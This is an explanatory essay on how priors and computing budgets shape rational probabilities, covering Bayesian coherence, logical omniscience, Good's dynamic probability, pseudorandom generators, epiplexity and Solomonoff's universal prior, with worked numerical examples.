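# How Priors and Computing Time Determine Rational Probabilities: Bounded Reasoners and Ideal Agents such as AIXItl

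## Background: priors, updating and the cost of computation

Bayesian epistemology uses probability theory to study how strongly a rational agent should believe things and how evidence should change those beliefs. In its standard form, the probability an agent should assign to a claim depends only on what the agent believed beforehand and what it has observed since, not on how long the calculation takes. Real agents, human or machine, need time to compute, and some answers would take longer than the universe has existed. Theorists have studied reasoners with and without this limit. For example, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computation, and AIXItl, which has a fixed number of computing steps for each decision.

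### Credence, prior and posterior

A credence is how strongly an agent believes a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms for credences that most Bayesians accept. The first, probabilism, applies at a single moment. It requires that an agent's credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, are non-negative and add up to 1. The agent's credence in any proposition must also equal the sum of its credences in the possibilities where that proposition is true. An agent that meets these requirements is called coherent.

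Coherence requires an agent to give every logical truth a credence of 1, however long its proof, because a logical truth holds in every possibility. To do this, the agent would need logical omniscience, which is knowledge of every logical consequence of its beliefs.

The best-known argument for coherence is about betting. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.75 in some claim A and 0.30 in its negation, and treats each credence as a fair price. It will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false, so it spends $105 on two tickets that together pay exactly $100 either way. Critics reply that a person who hates gambling might be very confident of A and still refuse the bet, and that losing money is a practical fault rather than a fault in one's beliefs. An argument Joyce published in 1998 leaves money out and treats a credence as an estimate of a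 truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If the same agent lowers both credences by 0.025, to 0.725 and 0.275, they add up to 1. These coherent credences are slightly closer to the truth in both cases, since the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.1525 to about 0.1513 if A is true, and from 1.0525 to about 1.0513 if A is false.

The second norm, conditionalization, covers learning. *Superconditioning* (2024), a paper on belief change, gives the usual definition of the probability of A given E:

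P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E), where P(E) is above zero.

An agent that learns E and nothing else should adopt P(A | E) as its new credence in A. To do this, it sets the probability of every possibility that E rules out to zero and multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1. This preserves their ratios, so if one remaining possibility was twice as probable as another, it still is.

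Bayes' rule follows in one step. For a hypothesis H, the probability of "H and E" equals the probability of E given H times the probability of H, so

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is the prior, the agent's credence before it takes in the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the credence afterwards. To get P(E), the agent multiplies prior by likelihood for H and each rival hypothesis, then adds the results.

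Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and it lands heads three times in a row. The likelihood is 1 for the two-headed coin, which always lands heads, and 1/8 for the fair coin. An agent that began with a credence of 0.1 in "two-headed" computes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for "two-headed" and 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125 for "fair". Its posterior for "two-headed" is 0.1 / 0.2125, or about 0.47. An agent that began at 0.5 gets 0.5 / 0.5625, or about 0.89. Both agents updated correctly on the same tosses, yet the first still leans towards a fair coin while the second is nearly convinced the coin is two-headed.

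More tosses would bring the probabilities closer together. Each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed, so three heads multiply them by 8 and ten heads by 1,024.

| Prior for "two-headed" | After 3 heads | After 10 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.506 |
| 0.1 | 0.471 | 0.991 |
| 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.999 |

An agent that starts at exactly zero stays there, because no evidence can multiply zero into anything else.

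Agreement is harder to reach when the hypotheses are less tidy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, and wonders about the next one. The two norms alone do not determine whether that person should become more confident that the next raven is black, because two coherent agents can have different priors. One might spread its prior evenly over every possible sequence of black and non-black ravens. It then treats each raven like a toss of a fair coin, so its credence that the next is black is still 0.5 after a hundred black ravens. The other might spread its prior evenly over the proportion of ravens that are black, from none to all, and arrive at 101/102, or about 0.99.

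Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians want a further rule, traditionally the principle of indifference, which requires spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to. The raven example shows why that principle is controversial, since both agents followed it and differed only in how they divided up the possibilities. Solomonoff's universal prior is a more ambitious attempt at such a rule. It favours hypotheses that short computer programs can express, and it relies on an exact notion of a program.

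### Algorithms, machines and running time

*Turing machines* (Tamburrini, 1998) describes an algorithm, such as long division, as a "mechanical, stepwise, deterministic procedure". *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) made this idea precise by considering how a person calculates on paper. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its current state and the scanned symbol determine which symbol it writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next.

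Simple rules of this kind are enough for arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes an addition machine that represents the number n as a row of n + 1 ones. To add 3 and 4, it starts with four ones, a zero and five ones. It erases the leftmost one, moves right to the zero and changes it to a one, which leaves nine ones in a row. It then returns to the left end and erases another one, leaving eight ones, which represent 7.

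Turing also showed how to write the rules of any such machine as a string of symbols. A universal machine reads that string from its tape and computes whatever the described machine would compute. Ordinary computers work on the same principle: they store programs as data. A program therefore has a definite length in bits. Its length and running time both depend on the universal machine that runs it, so theorists choose one such machine in advance and call it the reference machine.

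Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* defines a function on the whole numbers as computable if some Turing machine can take any number n and produce the function's value after finitely many steps. A number with endless digits, such as pi, is computable if a machine can approximate it to any desired precision. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can compute everything that any algorithm can. However, they cannot answer some well-defined questions. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a particular symbol, such as 0. Running the machine answers the question if a 0 appears, but if none has appeared after a million steps, one may still appear later.

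A function counts as computable in this sense no matter how long the calculation takes. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, classifies problems by the time and other resources they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines an algorithm's running time as the number of basic steps it takes before it halts with an answer, and theorists usually track the worst case among all inputs of a given length. The length of a number is how many digits it has, so a short input can stand for an enormous number. For example, 60 binary digits are enough to write a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds.

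An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Euclid's algorithm, which checks whether two numbers share a divisor by repeatedly taking remainders, runs in polynomial time because it needs at most about five remainders per decimal digit. Trial division, which looks for a number's factors by testing the smaller numbers one at a time, takes exponential time because each extra binary digit doubles the work. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, an algorithm that needs n² steps handles an input of length 60 in a few millionths of a second, while one that needs 2 to the power n steps takes about 36 years. Doubling the computer's speed lets the exponential algorithm handle an input only one digit longer in the same time.

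Computer scientists generally treat polynomial-time algorithms as feasible and exponential-time algorithms as infeasible. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that this is rough. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001 to the power n steps is exponential, but in practice it would be far faster than one that takes n to the power 10,000. He defends the distinction partly on the empirical grounds that the problems people meet seldom have running times like these. The distinction also doesn't depend on details of the machine, such as whether it has one tape or two, although the exact number of steps does.

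Aaronson's most telling example is the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a given formal system, which the logician Kurt Gödel raised in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. An algorithm can solve it by checking every string of up to n symbols. But for proofs coded in a thousand binary symbols there are 2 to the power 1,000 strings, too many for any physical computer to check. Gödel wondered whether a much faster method could find the proofs in polynomial time. Computer scientists now call this question P versus NP, and Aaronson says nearly all of them work on the assumption that no such method exists. If they are right, an agent that must find the proofs itself would need an infeasible amount of computing time to become certain of every logical truth with a reasonably short proof.

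### The cost of an exact update

Applying Bayes' rule to two hypotheses about a coin takes a few seconds by hand. But suppose a doctor describes a patient with 30 yes-or-no variables for diseases, symptoms and test results. The most direct way to record credences about them is a table with one entry for each combination of answers, which would have 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, entries.

Suppose the patient has a fever and no rash, and the doctor wants to use this table to find the probability of measles by conditionalization. The other 27 variables are unobserved, so the doctor has to add up every entry with measles, fever and no rash, about 134 million of them, and divide by the sum of every entry with fever and no rash, about 268 million. Course notes from the University of Washington point out that the table takes a lot of memory to store and a lot of time to sum over, and that somebody also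 has to find a number for each entry. No doctor has seen enough patients to estimate a billion numbers from experience.

A laptop can hold a billion numbers, but each additional variable doubles the size of the table. A table for 60 variables has about a billion billion entries, and one for 300 has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman objected to Bayesian updating as an account of human reasoning. According to Feldman's (1989) review of Harman's book *Change in View*, Harman argued that a person would need prior probabilities for far more combinations of propositions than anyone could remember in order to be ready for whatever evidence might arrive. He called this a "combinatorial explosion" and concluded that belief is mostly all-or-nothing.

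The arithmetic does not fully support that conclusion. Harman's objection is decisive against an agent that stores every combination separately, but an agent can often avoid doing so. If the 30 variables are independent, 30 numbers describe them completely. If they form a chain, in which each variable depends directly only on the one before, 59 numbers are enough, and the sums also become short. Much practical work on probability in computer science consists of finding such structure. How well this works depends on the subject, and exact inference remains intractable in the worst case even when the description is compact.

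Likelihoods can also take a lot of computation. For the fair coin, 1/8 was obvious, but when the hypothesis is a detailed model of the atmosphere, someone has to run the model to find out how probable it makes tomorrow's rain. Until then, the likelihood used in Bayes' rule is unknown, even though the model already determines it.

Alan Turing, in a passage that Aaronson uses as his epigraph, described the assumption that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it meets the fact. He thought it "a very useful assumption under many circumstances", but false. Standard Bayesian theory makes the same assumption when it treats the posterior as already available to anyone who has the prior and the evidence. Suppose two agents have the same prior and the same evidence, and differ only in that one can take a thousand computing steps before it must answer and the other a trillion. Bayes'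 rule assigns them the same posterior, because computing time is not in the formula, but the agent with a thousand steps may have to answer long before it could compute that posterior. This raises the question of whether the two agents' probabilities should differ.

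## Why the right probability depends on computing time

Bayes' rule doesn't account for computing time because the laws of probability treat every question of logic and arithmetic as already answered.

### Logical omniscience

Suppose a statement A implies a statement B, so that B is true in every possibility where A is true. The probability of B then equals the probability of A plus the probability of the possibilities where B is true and A is false:

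P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

The last term cannot be negative, so B is at least as probable as A. This is plainly right when A is "it is raining hard" and B is "it is raining". But the derivation holds no matter how long it takes to see that A implies B. If A is the rules of arithmetic together with a definition of pi, and B is the statement that the sixth decimal digit of pi is 2, then A implies B, so an agent with credence 1 in A must also have credence 1 in B. The same holds for true statements about the trillionth digit, and about digits that no computer will ever compute.

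A coherent agent's confidence never falls as a proof gets longer, because each line is at least as probable as the premises that imply it. People do not reason like this, and often they are right not to. If a mathematician thinks that each step of a 1,000-step proof has a 99.9% chance of being free of mistakes, and that mistakes are independent, she should be only about 37% confident that the whole proof is sound.

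Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, show with an example that the problem also arises outside mathematics. A statistician wants the probability that a point picked at random inside a circle falls within the largest square that fits in the circle. By school geometry, the answer is 2/π. If she knows pi only as far as 3.14159, she can work out that the probability begins 0.6366 and that its fifth digit is either 1 or 2. Someone now offers her, for 63.662 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the point lands in the square. She cannot tell whether the price is fair, though it is in fact too high by about two hundred-thousandths of a cent. She has all the relevant evidence about an ordinary random event, yet she does not know her own probability for it.

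### Savage's challenge and Good's dynamic probability

Leonard Savage, a statistician and a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, raised this difficulty against his own theory in 1967. He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. The theory requires the person to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the bet could win. If the prize is $10 and the computing time costs $1,000, it is more sensible to treat the ten digits as equally likely and place the bet. Doing so is incoherent, but Savage thought that some departures from the theory were "even laudable". He wanted to know whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and was "inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate" that any attempt would end in paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking observed that the problem arises for logical consequences of every kind, not just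 for digits.

Savage had reason to expect trouble. "The sixth digit of pi is 3" is impossible, so it implies every statement, because there is no possibility in which it is true and the other statement is false. Suppose an agent gives it a credence of 1/10 and otherwise obeys the law that B is at least as probable as any A that implies it. The agent must then give every statement a credence of at least 1/10, including "1 = 2". To avoid this, the agent has to respect some implications and ignore others. Logicians have proposed several relaxed forms of coherence, which differ in which implications the agent must respect.

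The statistician I. J. Good accepted that a probability can change through thought alone. He called such a probability "evolving" and later "dynamic", and in 1977 he applied the idea to computer chess. A chess position already determines who wins under perfect play, so a logically omniscient player would have a credence of 0 or 1 in "White wins". A real player might begin at 60%, look four moves deeper, find that White loses a queen, and drop to 5%, even though the board hasn't changed.

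Prime numbers give a version with exact figures. Suppose an agent receives a whole number picked at random from those just below 10 to the power 20 and wants to know whether it is prime. About one number in 46 of that size is prime. The agent knows only trial division, so it divides by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and each prime that fails to divide the number raises its credence. (Much faster tests exist, but this agent has never heard of them.)

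| Primes tried without success | Number of divisions | Credence that the number is prime |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2.2% |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 4 | 9.5% |
| all below 1,000 | 168 | 27% |
| all below 1 million | 78,498 | 53% |
| all below 10 billion | about 455 million | 100% |

The agent's evidence is the same 20-digit number in every row, and an ideal agent would have reached 0 or 1 immediately. Still, the probabilities in the middle rows match actual frequencies. About 27% of the numbers near 10 to the power 20 with no prime factor below 1,000 are prime, so an agent that stops after 168 divisions and reports 27% will be well calibrated.

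A strict Bayesian might object that "dynamic probability" is incoherent. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe a way round this that uses another of Good's inventions, the Statistician's Stooge, an assistant who learns the full data and passes on only what the statistician has asked to hear. In the circle example, the assistant picks random points in the circle and reports how many land in a certain region, without saying that the region is the inscribed square. The statistician doesn't know the true hit rate, so she can coherently give it a uniform prior from 0 to 1. If 10^16 points give a hit rate of 0.63661977236, her posterior probability that the true rate lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990 is more than 0.999. The assistant knows that the true rate is 2/π and converts her answer into a probability of at least 0.999 that the sixth decimal digit of pi is 2.

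She has learned a digit of pi by conditionalization, but only because the assistant kept her ignorant. If he had told her which region it was, coherence would have required her to assign the exact value at once. Bayesians normally insist that an agent use all its evidence, and the trick works by breaking that rule. Seidenfeld and colleagues add that the statistician has to find a substitute quantity that matches what she knows about pi, and there is no general recipe for finding one.

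### What the prior allows and what the budget allows

Pi and the primes are awkward test cases because a shortcut may exist. Cryptographers have functions that they believe have no efficient shortcut, and with these one can vary the prior and the computing time separately.

A pseudorandom generator is a fast, deterministic function that turns a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. A generator G that turns k bits into n bits is pseudorandom if every polynomial-time algorithm answers "generator" almost equally often when given G's output on a random seed and when given n fair coin flips. The difference between the two frequencies must be negligible, which means that as k grows it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of k. Andrew Yao proved in 1982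 that this definition is equivalent to requiring that no polynomial-time algorithm that sees the first part of the output can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance.

Nobody has proved that such functions exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Proving that one-way functions exist would also prove that P differs from NP. People still rely on such functions all the time. For instance, the numerical library Jax generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

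Suppose an agent sees 1,000 bits and must give a probability that the next bit is 1. Its prior assigns probability 1/2 to the bits being fair coin flips and 1/2 to their coming from a particular generator with a random 20-bit seed. The agent runs the generator on each of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible seeds and compares the output with the bits it has seen. A wrong seed usually fails within the first few bits, and the chance that any wrong seed matches all 1,000 is negligible. A machine that tries a billion seeds a second finishes in about a thousandth of a second.

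If one seed matches, the agent applies Bayes' rule. The 1,000 bits had a probability of 2^−1,000 under coin flips and 2^−20 under the generator, so the odds in favour of the generator are now 2^980 to 1. The agent then runs the generator for one more bit and is practically certain that this bit will come next.

With a 128-bit seed the reasoning is the same, but the search is infeasible. The same machine would take about 585 years to try 2^64 seeds, which is only one in every 18 billion billion. Finding no match among them would be almost no evidence against the generator, since the agent would expect to fail either way. Its credence in the generator therefore stays at about 1/2. Its credence that the next bit is 1 also stays at about 1/2, because as far as it can tell the untried seeds are as likely to continue with a 0 as with a 1. That credence would be 1/2 even if the agent knew the bits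 came from the generator.

The prior also determines how much an agent can work out in a given amount of computing time. Suppose the agent suspects that whoever set up the 128-bit generator used the time in seconds, at some moment in the past year, as the seed. There are only about 31.5 million such seeds, so if the agent is right, it can find the seed in a fraction of a second by trying those first.

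The table shows the probability the agent assigns to the actual next bit, assuming that the generator produced the data and, for the last row, that the lazy-seed guess is also correct.

| Prior | 1,000 trials | 2^20 trials | 2^64 trials | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coin flips or generator with a 20-bit seed | about 1/2 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
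| Coin flips or generator with a 128-bit seed | about 1/2 | about 1/2 | about 1/2 | nearly 1 |
| The same, with the seed probably a recent clock time | about 1/2 | about 1/2 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

An agent whose prior includes only coin flips keeps its probability at 1/2 however much it computes. Even if it ran the generator on every seed and found the perfect match, it would regard the match as a coincidence, because it gave the generator a prior of zero. Unlimited computation cannot correct a prior that leaves out the truth. An agent also needs enough computation to work out what its prior implies, or including the truth in that prior is of little use.

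A failed search can also change a credence. Suppose the agent facing a 20-bit seed has tried half the seeds without a match. If the generator produced the bits, the chance of failing so far was 1/2, and if a coin produced them, it was practically 1. The agent's credence in the generator should therefore drop from 1/2 to 1/3. If the other half fails too, its credence should drop to zero. Good described this same kind of change.

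### The hard-coding problem

The pattern in the table does not literally extend to every single statement, because the best probability that T steps of computing can deliver for one statement is the same for a tiny budget T as for an unlimited one. Suppose the statement is that the next bit is 1. One program prints "probability 1" and stops, and another prints "probability 0" and stops. Both run almost instantly and one of them is exactly right, so more computing time cannot improve on it. The same is true of a statement about the trillionth digit of pi, or any other single statement with a definite answer, since some trivial program has the answer written into it.

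But the agent does not know which trivial program to run. Complexity theorists avoid this problem by asking how the running time grows when one program has to answer every question of a certain kind, rather than how hard a single question is. We can test an agent's forecasts in a similar way by fixing a class of questions and a way of drawing questions from it, choosing one program in advance, and scoring its forecasts on average.

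The logarithmic score is a convenient way to compare forecasters. A forecaster that gave probability p to what turned out to be true loses log₂(1/p) bits. It loses nothing if it was certain of the truth, 1 bit if it gave the truth probability 1/2, and an infinite amount if it ruled the truth out. Suppose someone draws a random 128-bit seed, shows a program 1,000 bits of the generator's output, and asks for the probability that the next bit is 1. A program that always answers 1/2 loses 1 bit per question. A program that always answers 90% loses 0.15 bits on about half the questions and 3.32 bits on the rest, for an average of about 1.74. A program that is always certain of a 1 eventually loses an infinite amount. A program that searches all the seeds loses almost nothing, but it needs far more computing time than any realistic budget allows. Provided the generator is secure, no program within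 the budget does noticeably better than losing 1 bit per question, so 1/2 is the best forecast by this score for a program with that budget.

A program could still score well by storing a long list of answers, so the score must also penalise the program's length. Each stored answer to a yes-or-no question makes the program about one bit longer and saves the one bit that a forecast of 1/2 would have lost, so memorising at best leaves the score unchanged. A program that exploits a real pattern has a fixed length and saves something on every question, so with enough questions its total savings exceed its length. Even without this penalty, a list wouldn't help against random 128-bit seeds, because the world's computers couldn't store one that covered a noticeable fraction of them. The definition of a pseudorandom generator that Finzi and colleagues use already accounts for memorising, because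 it requires the generator to withstand attacking algorithms that have stored hints of up to polynomial size for each seed length.

A drawback of this approach is that the best forecast depends on the class of questions. For example, about 2.4% of whole numbers near 2^61 − 1 are prime, as are about 4.7% of the odd ones. Numbers of the form 2^p − 1, where p is prime, are prime more often than other odd numbers of similar size, and 2^61 − 1 is prime. An agent should use any such feature that it can check within its budget, so the best program for a broad class will often sort the questions into narrower classes by itself. But someone still has to specify how often each kind of question comes up, which amounts to choosing a prior. The alternative is to put a prior directly on programs and penalise the slow ones, as speed priors do. Either way, the statement and the computing budget T are not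 enough to define the best probability.

### Information relative to an observer

Finzi and colleagues turned this kind of scoring into a measure of information. They consider a random quantity X, such as a string of n bits or a whole dataset, and all the programs that can give the probability of any possible value of X, and also generate samples of it, within T steps. The probabilities each program assigns must add up to 1. Among these programs, P* is the one that minimises

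|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E stands for the average over the possible values of X. The two parts of this minimum get separate names:

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Time-bounded entropy is the part of the data that the best program running within the time limit cannot predict. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the length of that program. It measures how much structure an observer with the same time limit can usefully learn. For n fair coin flips, the entropy is about n and the epiplexity is a small constant, since a very short program can assign every string the same probability. Both are small for a string that alternates between 0 and 1.

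A pseudorandom generator separates these measures from the older ones. Take the 1,001 bits that the generator produced from a random 128-bit seed. Claude Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable a source is, does not count the cost of computing and puts the string at 128 bits, the randomness in the seed. Finzi and colleagues proved that for a polynomial-time observer the entropy of n pseudorandom bits is almost n, while the epiplexity is almost constant. More exactly, if ε(k) is the largest advantage any such observer can get, then

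n − 2 − nε(k) < H ≤ n + c

for some constant c. The theorem concerns what happens as the seed grows, so it does not strictly cover one generator with one seed length. Roughly, though, the string that holds 128 bits of information for an unlimited observer holds about 1,001 for an efficient one. A deterministic program has added some 870 bits of apparent randomness, which Shannon's theory rules out.

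The definition averages over seeds because of the hard-coding problem. Each output has a short, fast program that prints it, namely the generator with the right seed written in. A measure of single strings, such as the length of the shortest fast program that prints the string, therefore gives each output a value of at most about 128 bits. This value does not account for the observer having to find the seed. Time-bounded entropy requires the same program for all seeds, so the right seed can't be written into it.

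Searching through all programs is impossible, so in their experiments Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, and counted arithmetic operations instead of steps. They estimated epiplexity from how much a model's prediction error fell during training. If the error never falls, there was nothing the model could learn; if it drops at once to its final level, there was little to learn; and if it falls steadily for a long time, the model kept learning structure.

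Some of the data came from cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, one of 256 fixed rules sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. In one experiment, the models were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. The dataset had 100 million tokens (the units of text a language model reads). Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the flips cancel out and the row has only shifted. The models learned this quickly, and the data had little epiplexity or entropy. With rule 30 they made no progress, so the data looked almost purely random. With rule 54 they improved slowly for as long as training went on, which indicates high epiplexity and a moderate amount of entropy.

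In all three cases the first row completely determines the last, so an ideal observer would have no uncertainty. For rule 30, updating 64 cells 48 times takes 3,072 simple operations, which a laptop could do in well under a thousandth of a second. Finzi and colleagues call the rule's outputs inherently intractable to predict with limited computation, which is therefore too strong for this experiment. The experiment measured how random the data looked to transformers trained in a certain way, a much narrower class of observers than the definition allows.

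Another of their experiments is closer to the seed search. Each example starts with a random row of 32 cells, and the computer applies rule 30 four times. The model is given the starting row with the first h bits deleted and has to predict the final row. If h is zero, the input determines the final row. If h is 5, there are 32 possible starting rows, and even an ideal observer would have a loss of about 5 bits. The trained models reached this ideal loss of h bits, but the computing they needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if they were applying the rule to every possible starting row and eliminating those that did not fit.

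Models with a smaller compute budget were therefore more uncertain about the same data, and the designers knew exactly how much of that uncertainty came from the missing bits and how much from limited computation. However, the exponential growth may partly reflect the use of transformers. After four steps, each cell depends on only nine of the original cells, so a purpose-built program could work along the row piece by piece and avoid listing every combination. Epiplexity also rose as the models had to work out the missing bits, because this required a method of inference that the program that made the data never needed.

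More computing does not always reveal more structure. In a further test with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that could work through the intermediate rows. With little compute, the direct models did better, and they had to learn more as compute increased, probably about the moving patterns that the rule produces and how these collide. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step models did better and the estimated epiplexity suddenly fell, because an observer with enough compute to run the rule needs to know only the rule.

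### Whether the limited agent is merely defective

A critic could accept all of this and still say that the true probability of the next bit is 0 or 1, because the seed determined the bit before the agent saw anything. On this view, an agent that assigns probability 1/2 is mistaken, perhaps excusably, even if its mistake can be defined precisely.

The critic is right that the unlimited agent does better, losing nothing on the logarithmic score while the limited agent loses 1 bit per question. But when a coin has landed under someone's hand, 1/2 is still the right credence for a person who has not looked, so 1/2 is not a mistake merely because the answer is already settled. The critic must instead argue that the person lacks evidence, whereas the agent's evidence already implies the next bit. This difference is why coherence permits a credence of 1/2 for the person and forbids it for the agent.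 It matters much less for what the agent should do, since neither can get from what they know to the answer with the computation available to them. A bookmaker who knew the seed could take money from the agent, just as one who had peeked at the coin could take money from the person.

Calling the agent incoherent also doesn't distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. An agent that picks a bit at random and declares itself certain will be wrong half the time, and when it is wrong, it has given credence 0 to something its evidence implies. Although it uses only credences of 0 and 1, it is no more logically omniscient than the agent that said 1/2.

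Seidenfeld and colleagues respond that incoherence comes in degrees. Rounding one's probabilities to ten decimal places or to two may lead to incoherent bets, but rounding to two is surely worse. They measure incoherence by how much an opponent can be sure of winning relative to the size of the bets. For a single credence P in a quantity whose value is already settled at c, one version of this measure is |c − P|.

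They also prove that an incoherent agent can learn. The statistician who wants to know 2/π can dismiss the assistant and start from a prior spread evenly from 0 to 1. This prior is incoherent because 2/π is a constant, but she can still update it on the random points using Bayes' rule. With enough points, her credences are almost certain to settle on 2/π, and her degree of incoherence then goes to zero.

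Measuring degrees of incoherence describes limited agents better than simply calling them defective, but it does not determine which credence an agent should adopt before it has the answer. An agent that assigns probability 1/2 to each pseudorandom bit has a degree of incoherence of 1/2 every time. An agent that guesses with complete confidence scores 0 on half the bits and 1 on the other half, so it also averages 1/2. Squared error, however, averages 0.25 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second, and the logarithmic score separates them even more sharply. Seidenfeld and colleagues did not design their measure to score forecasts, so this is not a flaw in it, but a limited agent also needs a standard of accuracy.

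A further result from Finzi and colleagues makes the charge of defectiveness harder to press. Consider a one-way permutation, a function f that reshuffles the strings of n bits and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Let X be a random string and let Y = f(X). A coherent agent must get the same probability for the pair whichever way it calculates:

P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y).

On the left side, an efficient agent loses n bits on X, which is random, and nothing on Y, which it can compute from X. On the right side, it loses n bits on Y and then more on X, because it cannot invert f, so the two sides are unequal. If one-way permutations exist, no polynomial-time agent that correctly predicts Y from X can satisfy Bayes' theorem in both directions.

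Such an agent could become coherent only by making its beliefs less accurate, even though coherence is supposed to improve them. For example, it could treat X and Y as two unrelated random strings, and its probabilities would then agree in both directions. But it would be ignoring something it could easily compute, and would lose 2n bits where the incoherent agent, working forwards, loses n.

The word "defective" is more useful for an agent that does worse than its computing budget allows. An agent that has a minute to compute and reports 1/2 with a 20-bit seed has failed to run a search that would have taken a thousandth of a second. If the seed has 128 bits, the agent could not have finished the search in a minute, and no better method is known.

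## The universal prior: inference with unlimited computation

An agent with unlimited computation could try all 2^128 seeds, so its probability for the next bit would depend only on its prior and its evidence. It would therefore need a good prior. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed what is now called the universal prior, which includes every pattern a computer program could produce and gives more weight to patterns that short programs can produce.

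### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on the reference machine. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program can print 1 in a loop. The first million binary digits of pi also have low complexity, even though they look random, because a short program can calculate them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because any program that prints them has to contain nearly all of the flips. There are 2^n strings of n bits and fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a million can be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string.

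The usual definition also requires that no program is the beginning of another. If the machine reads its program from coin flips, the chance that the flips spell out one particular program of L bits is 2^−L. The flips can never spell out two programs at once, so these chances add up to at most 1 and can serve as prior weights.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, credits the idea to three people who found it independently: Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin.

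No algorithm can compute K(x) for every string. Suppose a program of 5,000 bits could do it. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, find the first with a complexity above one million bits, and print it. But by definition no program that short can print that string. An algorithm can at most run all programs in parallel and record the shortest one that has printed x so far. This gives upper bounds on K(x) that fall over time, but a shorter program that would print x may always still be running.

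### From program lengths to predictions

Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the reference machine's output begins with x when its program tape holds fair coin flips. As Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, writes it,

M(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. To avoid counting anything twice, the sum includes only the part of each program that the machine has read by the time it finishes printing x. The programs here need not halt, since the machine prints its output bit by bit and never erases any of it. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

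Suppose the data so far are 0101, and only four programs produce output that begins this way.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 8/64 | 01, repeated forever | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 2/64 | 01011, repeated forever | 1 |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 010, then 1 forever | 1 |
| D | 5 bits | 2/64 | 0101, then nothing more | none |

The weights add up to M(0101) = 13/64. Only A continues with a 0, so the probability of 0 is 8/13, or about 62%. B and C continue with a 1, so the probability of 1 is 3/13, or about 23%. If the next bit is 0, B, C and D drop out and only A is left. On a real reference machine, infinitely many longer programs would also remain, so M's next prediction would still fall slightly short of certainty.

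The two probabilities add up to only 85%. The missing 15% belongs to program D, which prints 0101 and then runs forever without printing anything else. Because of programs like this, M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure, whereas for a true probability distribution the two sides are equal. Nobody can delete all the programs that stop printing, because no algorithm can identify all of them. Turing found the same obstacle when he asked whether a machine will ever print a 0.

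Solomonoff proposed scaling the predictions up so that they add to 1, which in the example gives 8/11 and 3/11. Other researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the data, or even the universe, will end. Sterkenburg is not persuaded, because one could record the end of the data in the sequence itself. He regards the semimeasure mainly as a technical device.

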